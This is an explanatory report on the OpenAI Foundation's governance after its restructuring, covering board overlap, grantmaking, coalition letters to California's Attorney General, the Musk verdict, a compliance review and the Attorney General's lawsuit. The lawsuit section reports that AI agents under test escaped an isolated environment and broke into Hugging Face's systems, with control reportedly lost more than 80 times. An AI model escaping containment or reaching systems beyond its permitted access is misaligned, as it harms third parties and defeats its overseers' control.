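Their main complaint was that the Foundation and the company had nearly the same board. Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. Aguilar asked whether the Foundation was real or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk." Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation contrasted the Foundation with the health foundations of the 1990s, whose boards were separate from those of the companies their money came from.

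The overlap weakens the Foundation's most important power. Its directors can dismiss the company's directors, but almost all of them would be dismissing themselves or their colleagues. Not For Private Gain considers the power "effectively meaningless" if they are loyal mainly to the company. The memorandum partly addresses this through annual training on the directors' separate duties, which the company's own chief compliance officer helps provide. It also required a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI met that term in September 2026 by appointing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, according to the coalition's *OpenAI Report Card*. However, the other directors can still easily outvote these two on a board of 11.

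The overlap should do less harm in safety decisions, where the law requires the directors on both boards to consider only the mission. It matters more in areas such as lobbying, where the company's directors may weigh the mission against profit. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told CalMatters that the agreement envisioned a "pretty active role" for the safety committee, but that much would depend on who its members were and how close they were to OpenAI.

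The coalition next objected that the Foundation's wealth depends on a single company. The nonprofit had net assets of only $14 million at the end of 2024, according to its tax return, and nearly everything it has gained since is a claim on OpenAI. If the company lost a quarter of its value, the Foundation would lose about $32 billion, more than the $25 billion it has pledged to medical research and "AI resilience," or work to reduce the risks of AI. The coalition planned to press the Foundation to diversify.

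The Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board, as Aguilar and Bracy pointed out, because its right to appoint directors comes from the Class N shares. But it would lose the votes that help it protect directors from removal by other shareholders.

OpenAI sees the link between the charity and the company as an advantage. Taylor (2025) argued in *Built to benefit everyone* that the Foundation's stake will be worth more as the company succeeds, and that the Foundation will spend the money on philanthropy. The Foundation's shares had risen in value by $10 billion by the end of 2025, which supports his argument. But the argument depends on the company continuing to grow, and it does not address the complaint about who makes the decisions.

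Some observers compare the Foundation to Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, which has become extremely rich by controlling a drug company. The Danish foundation is a good precedent for a charity that keeps most of its wealth in one business, but a poor one for sharing a board with that business, because its own board is fully independent. It also makes large and predictable grants every year.

Most large American foundations are private foundations, which must pay out about 5 percent of their assets each year. This rule does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation, which is legally a public charity despite its name. Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* why it still qualifies as a public charity after the restructuring. If the rule applied, the foundation would have to pay out about $6.5 billion a year on assets of $130 billion.

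In December 2025, the Foundation announced its first grants since the restructuring, worth $40.5 million, or about 0.03 percent of its assets. Howard called this "an embarrassingly small amount." According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, the unrestricted grants went to 208 community organizations out of nearly 3,000 applicants. The average grant was a little under $200,000. PICO California, a faith-based organizing network, received $450,000 and said it would stay in the coalition.

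It would be unfair to judge the Foundation by grants it made five weeks after the restructuring. Those grants were already its largest outside commitment, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025), and the nonprofit had given away only $7.5 million in 2024. By December 2026, it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. That is still far below 5 percent of its $167 billion in assets, or about $8.4 billion.

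Larger grants would not satisfy Bracy, who called the Foundation "a glorified corporate social responsibility program" whether it spent $50 million or $50 billion. She objects to the board's control, because no rule sets how much the charity must give away and most of the people who decide the amount also run the company.

### How the outcome compares with the first plan

Not For Private Gain, which had opposed any transfer of control, was more positive. It called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan but still considered the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. The main points of its comparison are below.

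| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the whole business | None | Approves safety decisions and appoints the company's directors |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all returns above the caps | Reportedly 9–19% | 26%, plus the warrant |

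The nonprofit did better under the October agreement than under the December plan on almost everything. Compared with the 2019 structure, it gained a large and definite shareholding but lost authority over most of the business. Not For Private Gain called the loss of the right to govern AGI "poignant," because OpenAI had created its for-profit arm in 2019 only to pay for that goal.

The agreement preserved some of the control over dangerous technology that mattered most to Not For Private Gain. The coalition had wanted both the money and the decisions placed under independent control, but the agreement did this for neither.

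Not For Private Gain raised a concern about the warrant, however. The extra shares depend on a tenfold rise within 15 years, so the Foundation, whose committee can halt a release, has a financial reason to favor speed.

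## Calls in 2026 to reopen the agreement

Bonta had agreed not to object to the restructuring on the condition that OpenAI had not left out any material facts. In May 2026 the coalition argued that he had reason to check whether it had. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI had gone to trial in federal court in late April, and private messages and sworn testimony from OpenAI's leaders were becoming public.

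### The coalition's letters of May 2026

EyesOnOpenAI (2026) announced a new letter to Bonta on May 6. The coalition wrote that OpenAI's leaders had judged the company's structure by what they personally stood to gain. It also wrote that OpenAI may not have fully accounted for the nonprofit's assets, and may have diverted some to enrich investors. It cited text messages between Sam Altman and two Microsoft executives, Satya Nadella and Kevin Scott, as a reason to ask whether Microsoft had hand-picked OpenAI's board.

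The coalition presented most of this as a possibility, and Bonta already knew of similar accusations from the 2025 petition when he signed the agreement. Evidence that OpenAI had hidden something from him would matter much more. Orson Aguilar said the trial increasingly suggested that OpenAI had "withheld important facts" while seeking Bonta's approval, but the coalition's announcement does not identify any of those facts.

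The coalition asked for less than it had in 2025. It wanted an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sold shares to the public, with the nonprofit receiving whatever it was owed. It also wanted Bonta to assess whether the Foundation's governance and its record under the agreement protected those assets from conflicts of interest. The coalition's stated goal was still to move the assets to an independent charity, but this was not one of its two requests.

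The announcement values the assets at "a minimum of $180 billion" without explaining the figure. A 26 percent stake would be worth about that much if the whole company were worth $690 billion. The Foundation's shares and warrant were already worth $167 billion at the end of 2025, so the figure seems to be the value of what the Foundation owned, not of what OpenAI still owed it. To show that the Foundation was underpaid, the coalition would need the valuation it was asking for.

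Later in May the coalition wrote to Bonta again, this time about OpenAI's contract to buy computing equipment from the chipmaker Cerebras Systems. Russell reports in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that Cerebras lists Altman, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, director Adam D'Angelo and co-founder Ilya Sutskever as investors. The coalition's *OpenAI Report Card* puts the contract at $20 billion and dates it to about two months after the October agreement.

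According to the coalition, these holdings triggered OpenAI's own disclosure policy and Section 5233 of California's Corporations Code, which sets out how a charity may approve a self-dealing transaction. Section 5233 may be difficult to apply because the October agreement leaves the directors' duties to Delaware law and the buyer appears to be the company, not the charity. The conflict of interest is clear, since Altman and D'Angelo sit on both boards. Whether it led to wrongdoing depends on whether directors with no stake in Cerebras knew about the holdings and approved a fair price.

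The coalition asked Bonta to investigate the contract, compel OpenAI to produce documents, and find out whether the company had withheld details from his office. OpenAI signed the contract after the agreement, so it could have withheld information about the deal only if it was already planning the deal in October.

There is no record that OpenAI or Bonta replied publicly to either letter. In July, Aguilar and Bracy wrote that the Attorney General had confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI in answer to a public records request. They did not say what the investigation covered. It probably did not begin with the cybersecurity incident that Bonta later sued over, because OpenAI had disclosed that incident only the day before their article appeared.

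The May 6 announcement quotes Aguilar, Catherine Bracy and Teri Olle of Economic Security California, but does not mention CalNonprofits or Geoff Green. There is no evidence that either signed or commented on the 2026 letters.

### What the verdict in Musk v. Altman left open

On May 18, 2026, the jury found for OpenAI and its executives because Musk had missed the deadline set by the statute of limitations. He had claimed that OpenAI accepted his money and then went back on its nonprofit mission. The verdict rested on timing, so it does not settle whether OpenAI breached a charitable trust or whether the nonprofit received a fair price in 2019 or in 2025.

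The verdict also does not prevent Bonta from suing. He was not a party to the case, and his deadline differs from a donor's. Section 12596 of the Government Code gives the Attorney General ten years to sue to enforce a charitable trust, so a claim over the 2019 transfer should remain possible until 2029. The October agreement appears to preserve his right to bring such a claim.

Still, the coalition could have benefited from a verdict for Musk. He had asked the court to give any damages to OpenAI's charity, so a win could have increased the charity's assets without any action by Bonta. The evidence remains public, but the coalition has no jury finding to cite on the underlying accusation.

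The verdict also removed an obstacle to OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public. In July, Aguilar and Bracy announced that the coalition had asked the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to make OpenAI disclose the risks of being controlled by a charity. They argued that a court or regulator might still order OpenAI to transfer more shares to the Foundation, which would reduce the value of other shareholders' stakes.

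According to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026), Montana's Attorney General, Austin Knudsen, and nine other officials had already approached the SEC about a different concern, Altman's investments in companies that deal with OpenAI. State pension funds would probably have to buy OpenAI's shares through pooled funds. A public offering would give the Foundation's shares a market price, but it would not show what the nonprofit's old claim to returns above the caps had been worth.

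### Compliance in the first year

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed 20 commitments OpenAI had made to the two Attorneys General. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and presumed compliance on another eight, often because there was no public sign of a breach. It called three "potentially noncompliant." The table gives its ratings for eight of the commitments and the one known later change.

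| Commitment | Rating in September 2026 | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors | Compliant | OpenAI has yet to confirm that this power will survive a public offering |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Potentially noncompliant | The rule is in the company's charter, but safety incidents cast doubt on how directors apply it |
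| Company gives the Foundation the staff and resources it needs | Potentially noncompliant | No staff are publicly known to work on overseeing the company |
| Most of the company's directors are independent | Potentially noncompliant | Only Altman is a manager, but most directors have business ties to OpenAI or interests in the sector |
| Independent directors run three board committees | Uncertain | OpenAI has not confirmed who sits on them |
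| A second director serves only on the Foundation's board | To be determined | Paul Christiano joined on September 9 |
| Company reports publicly each year on its mission | To be determined | OpenAI had published no report by September |
| Leaders meet regularly with the Attorneys General | Presumed compliant | Nothing about the meetings is public |

The Foundation appointed Christiano more than six weeks before the deadline, but in its October report card the coalition says the Foundation did "the bare minimum" and did it at the last minute. OpenAI's July appointments of David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards support the coalition's case better, because either could have joined the Foundation's board alone. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Not For Private Gain adds that Vélez and Vince both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

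Business ties of this kind are common on the two boards. Bret Taylor chairs both and also runs Sierra, a software company that the report card describes as an OpenAI partner. Altman has more than $2 billion invested in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI, including the fusion company Helion Energy, which was negotiating to sell electricity to OpenAI. None of these ties proves that OpenAI overpaid for anything. But the charity depends on disinterested directors to check such deals, and OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy.

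The two reports differ on OpenAI's mission. The report card says OpenAI removed references to safety from its mission statement, while Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI compliant on keeping the mission unchanged. Both could be right, because the report card dates the removal to the restructuring itself and Not For Private Gain looked for changes made afterward. The report card's headline says OpenAI has dismantled its safety teams since the change to the mission statement, but its text says four teams closed over roughly two years, so some of them must have closed before the agreement.

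Not For Private Gain focuses on whether the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can do its job. Zico Kolter, the chair, testified that the company had not resisted when the committee used its authority, and that the committee's requests for more information had delayed some releases. These are encouraging signs, but the committee's members are part-time directors, and it is not publicly known whether anyone told them about the failures that preceded the July incident. OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, dates from April 2025 and so does not mention the committee's power to stop a release. OpenAI promised in August to update the framework.

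### The Foundation's money and OpenAI's account

In July 2026, Aguilar and Bracy still put the Foundation's share of the company at 26 percent. Not For Private Gain valued the stake at close to $200 billion in September, about $70 billion more than when the Foundation received it. OpenAI had also proposed that AI companies, including itself, give the federal government a 5 percent stake. It has not said whether it would issue new shares or use existing ones, such as the Foundation's. If it used the Foundation's shares, the charity alone would bear a cost that new shares would spread across all shareholders.

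The OpenAI Foundation completed its first $50 million community fund with another $9.5 million in grants, and committed a further $50 million for 2026. In March, Taylor (2026) wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the restructuring gave the Foundation access to significant resources. The Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year on health, jobs, AI resilience and other programs. Not For Private Gain approved of these subjects and of several people hired to lead the work, but not of the pace. A billion dollars is about 0.5 percent of $200 billion, and the Foundation had hired its first full-time staff only in March and had no chief executive in September.

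Not For Private Gain also asked whether the Foundation was paying for things the company should buy. In June the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI, whereas Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute through their businesses. The sum may be small, but the objection is sound, because a charity gains nothing by spending its money on work the company would have funded anyway.

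OpenAI has said far more about the Foundation's grants than about its control of the company. Of the ten items on a news list published by the OpenAI Foundation, two announce new directors, most of the rest concern grants or charitable programs, and none has a headline that mentions oversight of the company. At the trial, Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety." He was answering a question about safety researchers, whom the Foundation does not need to employ, but he did not mention that the agreement gives a Foundation committee the final say on safety.

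OpenAI announced more outside checking on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Four organizations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) are to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. This may produce better evidence about safety than part-time directors could gather, but it does not make the Foundation more independent of the company.

### The Attorney General's lawsuit

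On the same day, Bonta sued OpenAI, though not on the grounds the coalition had given him. In July OpenAI had disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bonta announced an investigation in September. On September 30 he served a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

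The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, in violation of the Business and Professions Code's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He also alleges that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on a connected computer, making it a public nuisance under the Civil Code, which covers interference with rights that a community shares.

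Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases. Bonta is seeking civil penalties, restitution, the surrender of any profits from the alleged practices, and court orders to end those practices and the nuisance.

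OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said it would continue to work with Bonta's office.

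The lawsuit is a consumer protection and public nuisance case, not an action to enforce the October agreement or a charitable trust. The remedies Xinhua lists do not include a valuation of the charitable assets, a change to the boards or a transfer to other charities. Bonta may have chosen these laws because he can show that OpenAI misled the public by comparing its statements with its actions, whereas enforcing the agreement's safety clause would require him to prove what directors had in mind when they made a decision.

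The case could still produce evidence about the agreement. Bonta blames the incident on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability." If he proves that, it will be hard to argue that the company's directors considered only the mission when making decisions about safety, as the agreement requires. He also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. The agreement requires OpenAI's leaders to meet with his office regularly, but if he is right, any meetings that took place did not give him the information he wanted.

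The civil penalty is $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant. The Foundation is one of the defendants, and any penalty against it would come out of the charitable assets that the coalition had asked Bonta to protect.
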